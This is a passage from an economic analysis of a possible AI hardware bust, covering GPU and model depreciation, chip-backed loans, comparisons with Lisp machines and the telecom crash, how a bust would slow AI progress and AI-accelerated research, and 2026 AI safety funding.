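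Chips left idle for lack of electricity, like some of the Nvidia systems Amazon expected to receive early, miss their most profitable months. If the H100 in Zeoli's example had spent its first year in a warehouse, the owner would have lost $32,500 and gained perhaps $12,000 from an extra year at the end, for a net loss of about $20,000, or half the purchase price. Rents fell unusually fast in that period, so a year's delay should cost less when rents are steady. The owner's accounts wouldn't show the loss as it happened, because companies normally start depreciating equipment only when it is ready for use.

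Some chips may now be idle for a different reason. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows rental prices for the H100, H200 and B200 rising in the week to November 28. A few weeks of conflicting prices are not enough to tell whether the shortage is ending.

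### Models lose value faster than chips

Zhang and colleagues also measured depreciation, but of AI models rather than hardware. They used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models by changing one line of code. Each version of a model stays the same after its release, so any loss of customers comes from competition or changing needs rather than wear. The researchers multiplied each version's use by its price to track its share of the marketplace's revenue. The typical leading version lost half its share within 12 weeks of its launch period.

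The central estimate is that a version's share falls by 3.2 log points a year. Log points measure change on the scale of natural logarithms, so a version keeps e^(–3.2), or 4%, of its share after a year and loses 96%. The estimated range of 2.4 to 3.6 log points corresponds to losses of 91% to 97%. Newer versions from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share.

These figures are shares of a market that grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so the typical surviving version's dollar revenue hardly changed. OpenRouter's customers also switch more easily than large companies with long contracts do.

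A GPU can run new models after an old one loses its value, so it holds its own value longer. The A100's rental price fell by only about 0.2 log points a year, a sixteenth of the rate for models. The faster decline of models still matters to chip owners, because an AI company that stops paying to train new ones could soon lose the revenue that pays its computing bills.

### Loans that outlast the contracts

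A lender who accepts chips as security needs them to keep earning money until the borrower has repaid. In August 2026 CoreWeave took a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, backed by customer contracts that average about three years, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). In December it set terms on a six-year, $4.3 billion loan to buy Nvidia equipment for a contract with Meta, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026).

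Suppose a neocloud borrows $100 million to buy 2,500 H100s and repays $20 million a year, plus interest. When its customers' three-year contracts end, it still owes $40 million. If the chips are rented 70% of the time at $2.35 an hour, they would earn $60 million over the loan's last two years, after subtracting Zeoli's estimate of running costs. At $1.70 an hour they would earn $40 million, which leaves nothing for interest, and at $1 they would earn only $18 million.

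A reliable customer matters more to a lender than the chips do, at least while the contract lasts. Moody's rated a $1 billion loan to the neocloud Lambda investment grade (Baa1), and the loan is for serving two customers with strong credit (Global Data Center Hub, *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt*, 2026).

If a borrower defaults, its lender may have to run a data center. Under a $5 billion debt deal from 2025, xAI's lenders can take over its cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis and rent it out until they recover their money. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, points out that the cluster's value depends partly on the engineers who know how to keep it running, and they could leave. Lenders would also have to find new tenants while rents were low enough to have caused the default.

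### Buildings and grid connections

Chips are the most expensive part of an AI data center, but the rest lasts much longer. If $65 billion of a $100 billion investment goes to servers and networking, as at Alphabet, cutting their life from six years to three adds $10.8 billion a year to depreciation. The increase would be $16.7 billion if the same cut applied to the whole investment. The other $35 billion would depreciate by only $1.2 billion a year if it lasted 30 years.

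Lenders who finance a building can therefore wait longer for repayment, though the building still needs a tenant. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee $105 billion for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, in return for a promise that the campus will use only Nvidia equipment. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way.

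New chips may need stronger floors, more power or liquid cooling, so some buildings will need expensive changes before they can hold the next generation. A grid connection should keep its value best, because it can power any maker's chips and new connections are scarce.

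## What the earlier failures share, and how far they match today

The table compares the accelerators of 2026 with four ventures in specialized AI hardware that had collapsed by the late 1990s. The cheaper alternative in the earlier cases was a general-purpose computer, but for accelerators it could be a CPU or another company's accelerator. The last column covers both.

| | Lisp machines | Fifth Generation | Connection Machines | Neural-network chips | Accelerators in 2026 |
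|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of market | $200 million in 1986 | No market; $417 million invested in all | About $265 million in 1991, for all massively parallel computers | Unknown; Adaptive Solutions took in $3.8 million in a good quarter | $115.8 billion in one quarter at Nvidia alone |
| Advantage over the cheaper alternative | Large in 1981, small by 1988 | None by 1993 | Large on repetitive scientific problems, until rivals used similar chips | Up to 2,400 times, against a probably untuned program | 29 times over CPUs for the first TPU; rival accelerators may be cheaper than Nvidia's |
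| Yearly improvement of the alternative | About 39% | 52% to 58% | 52% to 58% | 52% to 58% | About 3% for CPU speed; much more for rival accelerators |
| Main buyers | Universities, laboratories, defense contractors | The project itself | DARPA and public laboratories | A few makers of recognition systems | Hyperscalers and the AI companies they serve |
| Software lock-in | Weak outside a small group of programmers | Its own language kept users away | Weak | Its own languages kept users away | Strong, especially for small customers |
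| Source of finance | Venture capital and share sales | Japan's government | Investors and DARPA | Intel, investors, small military grants | Profits, debt, investors and suppliers |
| Immediate cause of failure | Buyers chose workstations or had enough machines | Public money ended | Losses and rent after DARPA's help shrank | Too few orders | No collapse so far |
| What survived | Lisp software and garbage collection | Free software and trained researchers | Parallel computing on ordinary chips | Neural-network software | Not yet known |

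All four had to compete with ordinary processors that improved by roughly 40% a year or more. CPU improvement has slowed so much since then that CPUs are unlikely to replace accelerators in data centers, but buyers could find other substitutes.

### What could play the part of the Sun workstation

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are the nearest equivalent on sale today. They threaten Nvidia's profit more than they threaten the total amount of computing customers buy. At a gross margin of 73%, a system Nvidia sells for $100 costs it $27 to supply. If competition pushed the margin down to 50%, the price would fall to $54. Customers who wanted the same number of chips would then pay Nvidia 46% less, but factories would make just as many. Competition would first remove "bottleneck rents", the extra money a seller can charge while a product is scarce. Wang and Chen think these rents make up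 part of the big infrastructure companies' profits.

Cheap accelerators could hurt the owners of older chips more than they hurt Nvidia. A neocloud that borrowed $40,000 for each H100 would have to match the rental prices of competitors who had paid far less for the same computing power, while still owing the same debt. Some neoclouds could go bankrupt even as the world's supply of computing power kept growing.

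The effect of more efficient models is harder to judge. If a new model does a task with a tenth of the computing, total demand for computing falls only if AI use grows less than tenfold. Spending rose after DeepSeek's R1, whereas buyers in the 1990s had little use for faster neural chips once a workstation could keep up with human speech. Coding agents can put much more computing to use because they can work without anyone reading along, though somebody still has to want the results enough to pay for them.

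The closest match to the Sun workstation may be an ordinary laptop, which people have already bought for other reasons. A model with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each fills 4 gigabytes and must be read from memory once for each token. A laptop that could read 100 gigabytes a second would therefore write up to 25 tokens a second, faster than most people read. A model with a trillion weights would fill 500 gigabytes and wouldn't fit. If most customers decided that the small model was good enough, data centers would lose the work, and total demand for accelerators and Nvidia's margin would both fall. Cloud revenue growth in 2026 suggests that this hasn't happened on a large scale.

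### Why lock-in didn't save Symbolics

Most of Symbolics' customers left even though they loved its software. They had written their programs in Lisp, a language that any company could implement, so once Lucid sold a good version for Sun workstations, they could move without rewriting everything.

Almost no outside company wrote software that ran only on Symbolics' machines, so customers had few other reasons to stay. Symbolics had also built excellent tools for Fortran, C and Ada, which might have attracted a wider group of programmers, but Weinreb says the company never advertised them.

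Outside developers have written far more software for CUDA than they did for Lisp machines. PyTorch could still make it easier to move AI programs to rivals' chips, as standard Lisp made it easier to move Lisp programs to Sun workstations. But Nvidia has kept most of its share so far, probably because large AI systems depend on tuned kernels and fast networks far more than a Lisp program depended on its machine.

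Nvidia's lock-in is weakest among its largest customers, which can best afford to move their software. Lock-in also can't make a customer buy more. Many of Symbolics' customers kept the machines they had, and a hyperscaler could likewise keep using CUDA on the chips it owns and order no new ones for a year.

### Defense agencies and hyperscalers

Nvidia depends on a few large buyers, as Thinking Machines did. But DARPA paid for Connection Machines out of its budget whether or not they earned anything, so a newspaper story or a change in priorities was enough to reduce its support. Amazon rents accelerators to customers and has reason to keep buying them as long as the rent covers the cost.

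OpenAI's investors resemble DARPA more than Amazon does, because they are paying for results they expect years from now. Their money covers part of OpenAI's computing bills, so the hyperscalers' demand for accelerators is less independent of these investors than it looks. But the hyperscalers also use accelerators for advertising, search and other profitable services.

Buyers are also more likely to cut spending at the same time now. When DARPA reduced its help to Thinking Machines, other agencies took over part of the cost. Today's hyperscalers borrow from the same lenders and sell to many of the same AI companies, so the same bad news could lead all of them to invest less. No other group of buyers could replace the $720 billion to $740 billion that four of them plan to spend in 2026.

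### Four failures, chosen because they failed

The earlier cases can show how specialized hardware fails, but not how often, because a list of failures leaves out successes such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPU. The TPU was worth building even though Google was at first its only customer.

That TPU also shows why a feature common to the failures may be a poor warning sign. If 90% of failed ventures and 80% of successful ones depended on a few buyers, learning that a new venture did too should raise an estimated 50% chance of failure only to 53%. Nobody has counted enough failed and successful ventures to know the real percentages.

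Even a random sample of four would be weak evidence. If only 47% of all such ventures failed, four chosen at random would all fail about one time in 20. The actual cases are also not independent, because the same improvement in microprocessors hurt most of them, and DARPA's money supported both Lisp machines and Connection Machines.

Today's boom is also much larger. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter, multiplied by four, is about $463 billion, some 2,300 times the Lisp machine market of 1986, which was about $200 million. American consumer prices have roughly tripled since then, so the ratio is nearly 800 after inflation.

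Higher sales volume used to give general-purpose hardware an advantage over specialized hardware, but Nvidia now sells so much that even a $725 million chip design costs less than 1% of one quarter's revenue. However, a struggling maker in the 1980s needed only a modest government order to keep going, and no plausible government order could replace the lost sales if AI companies stopped buying today.

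### The telecommunications crash

The telecommunications boom was closer in scale to today's accelerator boom. It began in 1997 after changes in technology and regulation, and a dramatic bust began in 2000, according to *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003). Companies borrowed heavily to build networks of optical fiber, thin glass strands that carry data as light. Noam (2006) puts the industry's worldwide debt at over $1 trillion.

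The builders of fiber networks expected far more traffic than they got. Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that the length of long-distance fiber in the United States grew about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Better equipment at the ends of the fibers could send about 100 times as much data through each one. Together these changes raised potential capacity about 500-fold, while demand grew only about fourfold.

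By Odlyzko's 1997 figures, total demand for long-distance bandwidth would grow fourfold in four years. The internet used 10% of the bandwidth and was doubling every year, so after four years it needed 1.6 times the whole network's 1997 total. Private business lines used 45% and grew by 40% a year, reaching 1.7 times that total. Voice calls used the other 45% but grew by only 10% a year, reaching about 0.7 times, which brings the sum to 4.0. Many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would have multiplied it by about 25,000 over four years instead of the actual 16.

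Most of the glut therefore came from better equipment rather than digging. AI has a similar risk, because better software and more efficient models can raise the output of existing chips. If each chip produced 30 times as many tokens and customers wanted only 10 times as many, data centers could have too much capacity without installing another chip.

Contemporary estimates of unused fiber varied because people measured different things. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography that 10% of fibers carried traffic and that 10% of the channels in those fibers were in use, or about 1% of the potential total. But eWeek's *Study* describes a study of 22 American routes, which concluded that 63% were at or near capacity and that the glut was largely a myth. Both could be roughly right, since a carrier may have filled all its installed equipment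 while most of its fibers lay dark. Carriers could add equipment in stages as needed, so fully used equipment didn't prove that capacity was scarce.

Prices are better evidence of a glut. Beckert (2002), in *Bandwidth price collapse*, found that bandwidth prices had fallen by more than 90% in two to three years on most routes. A cable already in the ground costs little to use, so an owner short of cash would accept almost any price. Bankruptcy pushed prices down further, because a buyer who got a failed network for a tenth of its construction cost could charge less than healthy competitors still paying off their debts. Lenders who seize a neocloud's GPUs could depress rents in the same way, at least until rents no longer covered the running costs.

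### Lucent's loans to its customers

Lucent, which AT&T had split off in 1996, made equipment for telephone and data networks. It lent money to its customers so they could buy that equipment, and Tech Monitor called it the most aggressive of several suppliers, including Nortel and Motorola, that used such offers to win start-up carriers. These figures come from Lucent's *Annual Report 2002* (2002) and Lucent's filing for fiscal 2001:

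| Fiscal year (to September) | Loans and guarantees promised at year-end | Amount customers had used | Charge for bad debts during the year | Profit or loss from continuing operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $8.1 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 2001 | $5.3 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.2 billion | –$14.2 billion |
| 2002 | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.3 billion | –$11.8 billion |

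The credit in use rose by $1 billion in fiscal 2001, while Lucent was cutting the amount it promised. A supplier can easily promise credit in a boom, when customers can also borrow elsewhere, but customers may draw on it just as their finances worsen. The American carrier Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, and the phone company One.Tel collapsed the next month. Those two and one other project accounted for about $1.3 billion of that year's charges. By September 2002 Lucent had set aside about $950 million against the $1.1 billion still outstanding, so it expected to recover very little.

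These loans were not the main reason for Lucent's collapse, though they are the best-known part of its story. Bad-debt charges in fiscal 2001 and 2002 totaled $3.5 billion, about 13% of its $26 billion in losses. Revenue fell by 26% and then by 42%, or 57% in total. Lucent attributes this mostly to lower investment by established carriers, and much less to customers' weak finances. Its five largest wireline customers accounted for about 45% of the wireline business's decline in fiscal 2002. Lucent also had factories and inventory it no longer needed, and its gross margin fell from at least 40% to under 10% in fiscal 2001.

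Nvidia could lose more from a cut in hyperscalers' orders than from its investments in customers. Tunguz (2025), a venture investor, calculated that Nvidia's direct investments equaled 67% of its yearly revenue, compared with 24% for Lucent's commitments. Of his $110 billion total for Nvidia, $100 billion was an announced plan to invest in OpenAI. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, and its revenue has nearly tripled since his calculation.

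Adding that $30 billion, up to $10 billion for Anthropic and the $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus gives a rough new total of up to $145 billion, or about 31% of Nvidia's annualized revenue. This total leaves out smaller deals and mixes shares with a guarantee that may never take full effect. It equals less than seven months of Nvidia's recent profit, while Lucent's $8.1 billion equaled more than five years of profit at its fiscal 2000 rate. Nvidia is much better able to absorb such losses than Lucent was, though the bust that caused them would also shrink its profit.

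### Defaults and reuse

Investors in defaulted telecommunications bonds lost most of their money. Altman and Bana (2003), in *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds*, counted a record $96.9 billion of defaults on risky North American corporate bonds in 2002. Communications companies accounted for about 52% of that total, and their bondholders recovered an average of 16.6 cents on the dollar. WorldCom, the largest of these companies, had a safe credit rating until May 2002 and defaulted about two months after losing it. Altman and Bana think it failed because it lost its credibility and could no longer refinance its debt. WorldCom had also reported fraudulent earnings, so its case is only a limited guide to companies with honest accounts.

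People kept using the phone and the internet throughout the crash. Odlyzko points out that total revenue from telecommunications services was still growing, and that it was the equipment suppliers who were hit. Noam reports that capital investment fell by half before the industry stabilized in 2004.

Reusing the old fiber took longer. Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* reports that companies laid comparatively little new fiber for most of the following decade. Some customers began to use the old fiber, and the share of American academic institutions with a dark-fiber link to their internet provider rose from 29% in 2005 to 47% in 2011. That year, companies installed about 19 million miles of new fiber, the most since 2000.

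In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, Odlyzko (2023) gives his impression that much of the fiber laid around 2000 never carried any data, though he says he would like better evidence. Carriers had often buried four pipes and filled only one, and when improved fiber came on the market, they sometimes pulled it through the empty pipes. If he is right, the pipes were the most useful thing the boom left behind, which suggests that the buildings and grid connections of AI data centers could be worth more after a bust than the chips inside them.

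### Where the telecommunications comparison fails

In several ways, the telecommunications crash resembles the present more than the AI hardware failures do. The technology was useful and demand kept growing, but suppliers depended on their customers' capital spending, and many of those customers depended on lenders. Lucent estimated that about 50 carriers accounted for 70% of the industry's spending in 2001. Accelerator purchases are more concentrated.

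Global Crossing failed even though its demand forecast was about right. According to Odlyzko, its business plan assumed that traffic would double every year. The company also assumed, wrongly, that competitors would struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. A neocloud could likewise forecast AI demand correctly and still fail because too many others had built for the same customers.

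Unlike most dark fiber, though, accelerators are in use soon after they have power. Rents rose during 2026, and the shortage of electricity limits how quickly anyone can overbuild. Tunguz also noted that Nvidia's biggest customers were very profitable, unlike many of Lucent's. That is still true, but most of the hyperscalers now have negative free cash flow, so the contrast is weaker than when he wrote.

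A glut of chips would probably also end sooner than the fiber glut did. Between 1997 and 2001, the growth factor for fiber capacity was 125 times that for demand. Even if the networks had started out full, demand growing at the same pace of about 41% a year would have needed 14 years to catch up. If data centers had twice the computing that customers wanted, the same growth would absorb the excess in about two years. It would take longer if the bust reduced demand or if better software kept adding capacity, but the retirement of old chips would shorten the wait. A carrier could still use a pipe in 2011 that was buried in 2000. An H100 bought in 2023 will be fully depreciated by 2029 and competing with chips several generations newer.

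## What a bust would do to the pace of AI development

After the Lisp machine market collapsed in the late 1980s, AI researchers could carry on with cheap computers, and a $14,000 Sun workstation was enough for many of them. Training a leading AI model now takes a data center, so a bust could slow research much more than it did then. How much more depends mainly on whether better algorithms can make up for slower growth in computing power.

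### AI research after 1987

At a 1984 conference, Roger Schank and other leading researchers warned of an "AI winter". They expected confidence to fall among researchers, then journalists, then funders, until serious research stopped.

By 1985 companies were spending over $1 billion a year on AI, mostly on in-house AI departments. Many later abandoned their expert systems, which were hard to update and made absurd mistakes when given unusual inputs. DARPA's Strategic Computing program cancelled new spending on AI in 1988. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell far below its mid-1980s peak, and Japan's ICOT lost more than half its researchers.

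But serious research didn't stop. In 1989 Bell Labs researchers trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, and in 1990 an IBM team published a statistical method for translating between languages. Long short-term memory, a kind of neural network that Google later used for speech recognition, dates from 1997. An earlier winter had even less effect on the number of researchers. The historian Thomas Haigh points out that the main professional group for AI had 1,241 members in 1973, when a critical report led Britain to cut AI funding, and about 3,500 five years later.

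The hardware collapse probably didn't cause much of the decline after 1987. Symbolics began losing money in 1986, before the worst of the cuts, but its failure can hardly have left researchers short of computers, since cheaper ones from Sun were a major cause of it. The bankruptcies may have hurt AI's reputation, but the hardware makers and the researchers mostly suffered from the same causes, because both depended on DARPA's money and on companies' hopes for expert systems.

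### Spending, price-performance and algorithms

Leading models improve mainly because developers spend more on computing, each dollar buys more of it, and better algorithms achieve more with it. The first two determine training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for leading models was growing 4 to 5 times a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, meaning that a year's improvements have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 3.5. That figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 37.

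If spending froze and only price-performance improved, training compute would take 13.7 years to rise a hundredfold, compared with 3.1 years during the boom. These figures are based on training compute growing 4.5-fold a year during the boom and price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year (an assumed rate). The remaining factor of 3.2 comes from spending, including longer training runs and the use of more of a company's chips for one model. At g-fold growth a year, a hundredfold rise takes ln(100)/ln(g) years.

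Multiplying training compute by algorithmic progress gives effective compute, a rough measure of overall progress:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| The boom continues | 15.8 times | 1.7 |
| Spending freezes, algorithms improve as before | 4.9 times | 2.9 |
| Spending freezes, algorithms slow in proportion to training compute | 1.9 times | 7.5 |
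| Spending freezes, algorithms stop improving | 1.4 times | 13.7 |

The second row is only 1.2 years slower than the boom, while the third is almost six years slower.

Growth in training compute may slow even without a bust. The four hyperscalers' capital expenditure has nearly tripled in two years, growing about 1.7 times a year. With price-performance improving 1.4 times a year, the amount of computing power they add grows about 2.4 times a year. Training compute can grow 4.5 times a year while developers devote a rising share of their chips to their largest models, but that share can't rise forever.

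A company that freezes its chip budget still adds to its stock of chips. If it buys 1, 2 and 4 units of computing in successive years, it has 7 units. If its budget then stays flat and chips don't improve, it buys 4 more units every year. Provided it retires none, its stock grows by 57% in the first year, 36% in the second and 27% in the third. The stock would stay at 7 only if the company stopped buying chips entirely.

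### Cheaper chips and continuing revenue

A bust would make computing cheaper for anyone who could still pay. At October's H100 rent of $2.74 an hour, an AI company with $100 million can buy about 36 million hours. If its budget fell to $50 million but rents fell to $1, it could buy 50 million hours. Most owners would keep their chips running at that price, since even an old A100 costs only about $0.40 an hour to run. Companies locked into long contracts would benefit less, and rented H100s are a poor substitute for a large cluster of the newest chips.

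New chips would probably become cheaper too. If Nvidia's gross margin fell from 73% to 50%, the same money would buy 1.85 times as many chips, equal to nearly two years of price-performance improvement at 1.4 times a year. That gain would come only once, and a chipmaker with smaller profits might spend less on its next design. But chip prices kept falling fast through the telecommunications crash, so a bust wouldn't necessarily slow the yearly improvement.

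Rich companies and governments could buy the assets of failed companies, as Sun bought Thinking Machines' hardware business. Google or Meta could use a bankrupt neocloud's GPUs for its own research. A buyer of a failed AI company could get its models' weights, but the researchers might leave, as most of Groq's staff did.

Revenue from existing products would also continue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing 8 times a year in early 2026. Much of the speedup came from Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year. OpenAI's recent lack of growth shows how quickly such trends can change.

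OpenAI spends $2.09 for every dollar it earns, so without investors it would have to cut its spending by 52%. The cuts would fall mainly on research, because OpenAI has to keep serving customers to keep its revenue. Assuming that serving customers costs $0.60 per dollar of revenue, research spending would fall from $1.49 to $0.40 per dollar of revenue, a cut of 73%. Google could protect its research much better, since its advertising business makes a profit.

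In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht argues that AI progress would survive a market correction. He expects leading developers to lose some access to computing and a little talent, but thinks many researchers care more about the work than the money. He also argues that investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years of construction. The hyperscalers' long leases and purchase contracts support this claim. OpenAI's plans are weaker evidence for it, since much of what the company announced was probably never binding.

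### Share prices, construction and company failures

A fall in share prices would, by itself, slow AI development the least. Nvidia's customers increased their spending after the DeepSeek scare of January 2025. Lower share prices matter more to companies that pay for computing by selling shares, as Anthropic can now do. They also make it harder to keep researchers who are paid largely in stock.

A freeze in new construction would take longer to affect AI models but could slow their development for years. Chips already on order would keep arriving, and builders would finish many of the data centers that companies have already leased. Developers' computing capacity could keep growing for a year or two after the last new project began. Since a large model takes months to train, the slowdown would appear in new models even later.

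The failure of a leading AI company would disrupt research sooner. Its training runs could stop within weeks. But its customers could switch to another company's models, and rivals would hire many of its researchers, who would bring their knowledge with them, as Thinking Machines' engineers did when they went to Sun.

Lenders' reactions would matter more. Microsoft and other cloud providers depend on OpenAI for so much of their contracted business that its failure would give every lender a reason to reconsider data center loans. A failure that stayed within one company might delay progress by months, while one that stopped construction everywhere could lead to one of the outcomes in the lower rows of the table.

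### A model of slower growth in computing

Whitfill and colleagues measure progress by the time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete half the time. A horizon of one month means tasks that would take a skilled person a month. The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F converts effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute researchers use for experiments, and λ sets how much additional experiments help. A larger β makes each further improvement harder to find than the last.

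In the long run, the logarithm of A grows λ/β times as fast as the logarithm of E. If E stops growing, algorithms still improve, but by a smaller percentage every year. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a company's computing, and they note that both computing and time horizons had grown at steady rates since 2019. It follows that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing, so if computing grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

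To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two openly available families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use the same algorithms, so they differ mainly in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line, and one common slope explained about 91% of the variation. The test used only 30 data points, and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

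The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, in which computing grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. It projects that agents able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than under the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the flattening at the top of the graph is real, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

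None of these forecasts includes a bust. In all of them, OpenAI's computing keeps growing, but more slowly, so a freeze would cause longer delays under the same assumptions.

The forecast's dates are probably too late, because it assumes that time horizons double every seven months while computing grows at its old rate. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every three and a half months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Evidently, a new method can speed up progress more than the steady growth of computing would predict.

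### Whether better algorithms need more computing

An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers need experiments at a realistic scale, which cost more as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. Without investors, OpenAI would have to make cuts, and these would fall heavily on experiments.

DeepSeek developed R1 despite American limits on the chips it could buy. But OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked, which saved DeepSeek from testing many ideas that would have failed. In a worldwide bust, nobody would be running the expensive experiments that others could learn from. The 1990s are also a mixed precedent, because researchers invented long short-term memory on ordinary computers, but it became widely useful only when later hardware could run large versions of it.

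Researchers matter as well as computing. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add the number of researchers to the model, using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff was growing 1.6 times a year. With growth again measured in natural logarithms, the estimates imply that

pace of progress ∝ 1.31 × growth in computing + 0.64 × growth in research labor

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving the growth of computing would then slow progress by about 45% instead of 50%. If growth in computing fell from 4.5-fold a year to 1.4-fold, as in the freeze above, progress would fall to about a third of its old pace if OpenAI kept hiring and a fifth if it didn't. To keep the old pace, research labor would have to grow 17- or 18-fold a year. No company could hire that fast, so only AI could supply the extra labor.

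### AI that speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence that AI speeds up research comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Over 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's data on its models, computing and staff and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup.

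The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence, which it thought could help other developers.

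If the finding is right, it counts against the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that leaves out researchers, in which progress can double only if computing grows twice as fast. That version could still be partly right if Anthropic had greatly increased its computing for experiments, as distinct from training compute.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Algorithms are only one part of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms, so if computing power for experiments stays the same, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Because ideas also get harder to find, her final estimate is about ten times. Anthropic's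 staff informally report about 12 times.

Other estimates are much lower. In a note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) started from an eightfold rise in the amount of code they wrote. If coding had taken half their time before AI, this would make them 2.8 times as productive, assuming AI didn't help with anything else. In a separate survey, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI tools had raised the value of their own work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times.

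By Cotra's method, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes algorithmic progress 1.7 times as fast. At the growth rates used for the table above, overall progress would be only 1.3 times as fast, close to the assessment's lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's researchers may have become much more productive since the note appeared in July, and AI surely helps them with more than code. Still, doubling the pace of overall progress would require much larger gains than those reported in either the note or the survey.

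Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. But in late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. The two statements may be compatible if AI helps with many tasks but people still set the overall pace. The report is better evidence than an interview, though the situation could have changed in the weeks between them.

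### A bust that comes late

The longer the boom lasts, the more chips will remain after a bust and the more research AI will be able to do by the time the boom ends. If a company that relied on AI for most of its research had to lay off half its staff, it would lose less of its research capacity than a company making the same cut today. Its AI systems could also keep improving algorithms while it waited for money to buy more chips.

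Faster research would still be unlikely to make up for a freeze in spending. Suppose AI raised research labor tenfold in a single year, as much as Cotra's estimate of the entire gain so far. Under the equation that includes both computing and researchers, progress during a freeze would then run at about 84% of its pace before AI began to help. A company that had been moving at twice that pace would slow by more than half. Maintaining even the 84% pace would require another tenfold gain the next year.

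Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more worried about acceleration than about a slowdown, and emphasizes that the assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further. But the assessors studied a company whose computing was still growing, so they couldn't observe what happens when that growth stops. The equation also relies on estimates from when people did nearly all the research. AI might get more out of each experiment, and a late bust would then slow progress less than these figures suggest.

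AI systems that do research also run on chips. A company that couldn't buy more chips would have to divide the ones it had among customers, experiments and the AI systems that design the experiments. Without money from investors, it would probably have to give paying customers priority.

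## What a bust would do to safety funding

Donors will probably give about $1.8 billion to AI safety work in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. They pay for research on controlling AI systems, outside tests of AI companies' models, and policy work. Much of the money comes from people and foundations that own shares in AI or technology companies. A bust could therefore shrink their donations at the same time as it left AI companies, which also employ safety researchers, short of cash.

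### Who pays in 2026

The amounts below come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Many are guesses based on public statements, and the list counts some money twice because funders also give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna |
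| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Rich donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Mostly its stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Not stated, but it also invests in companies |
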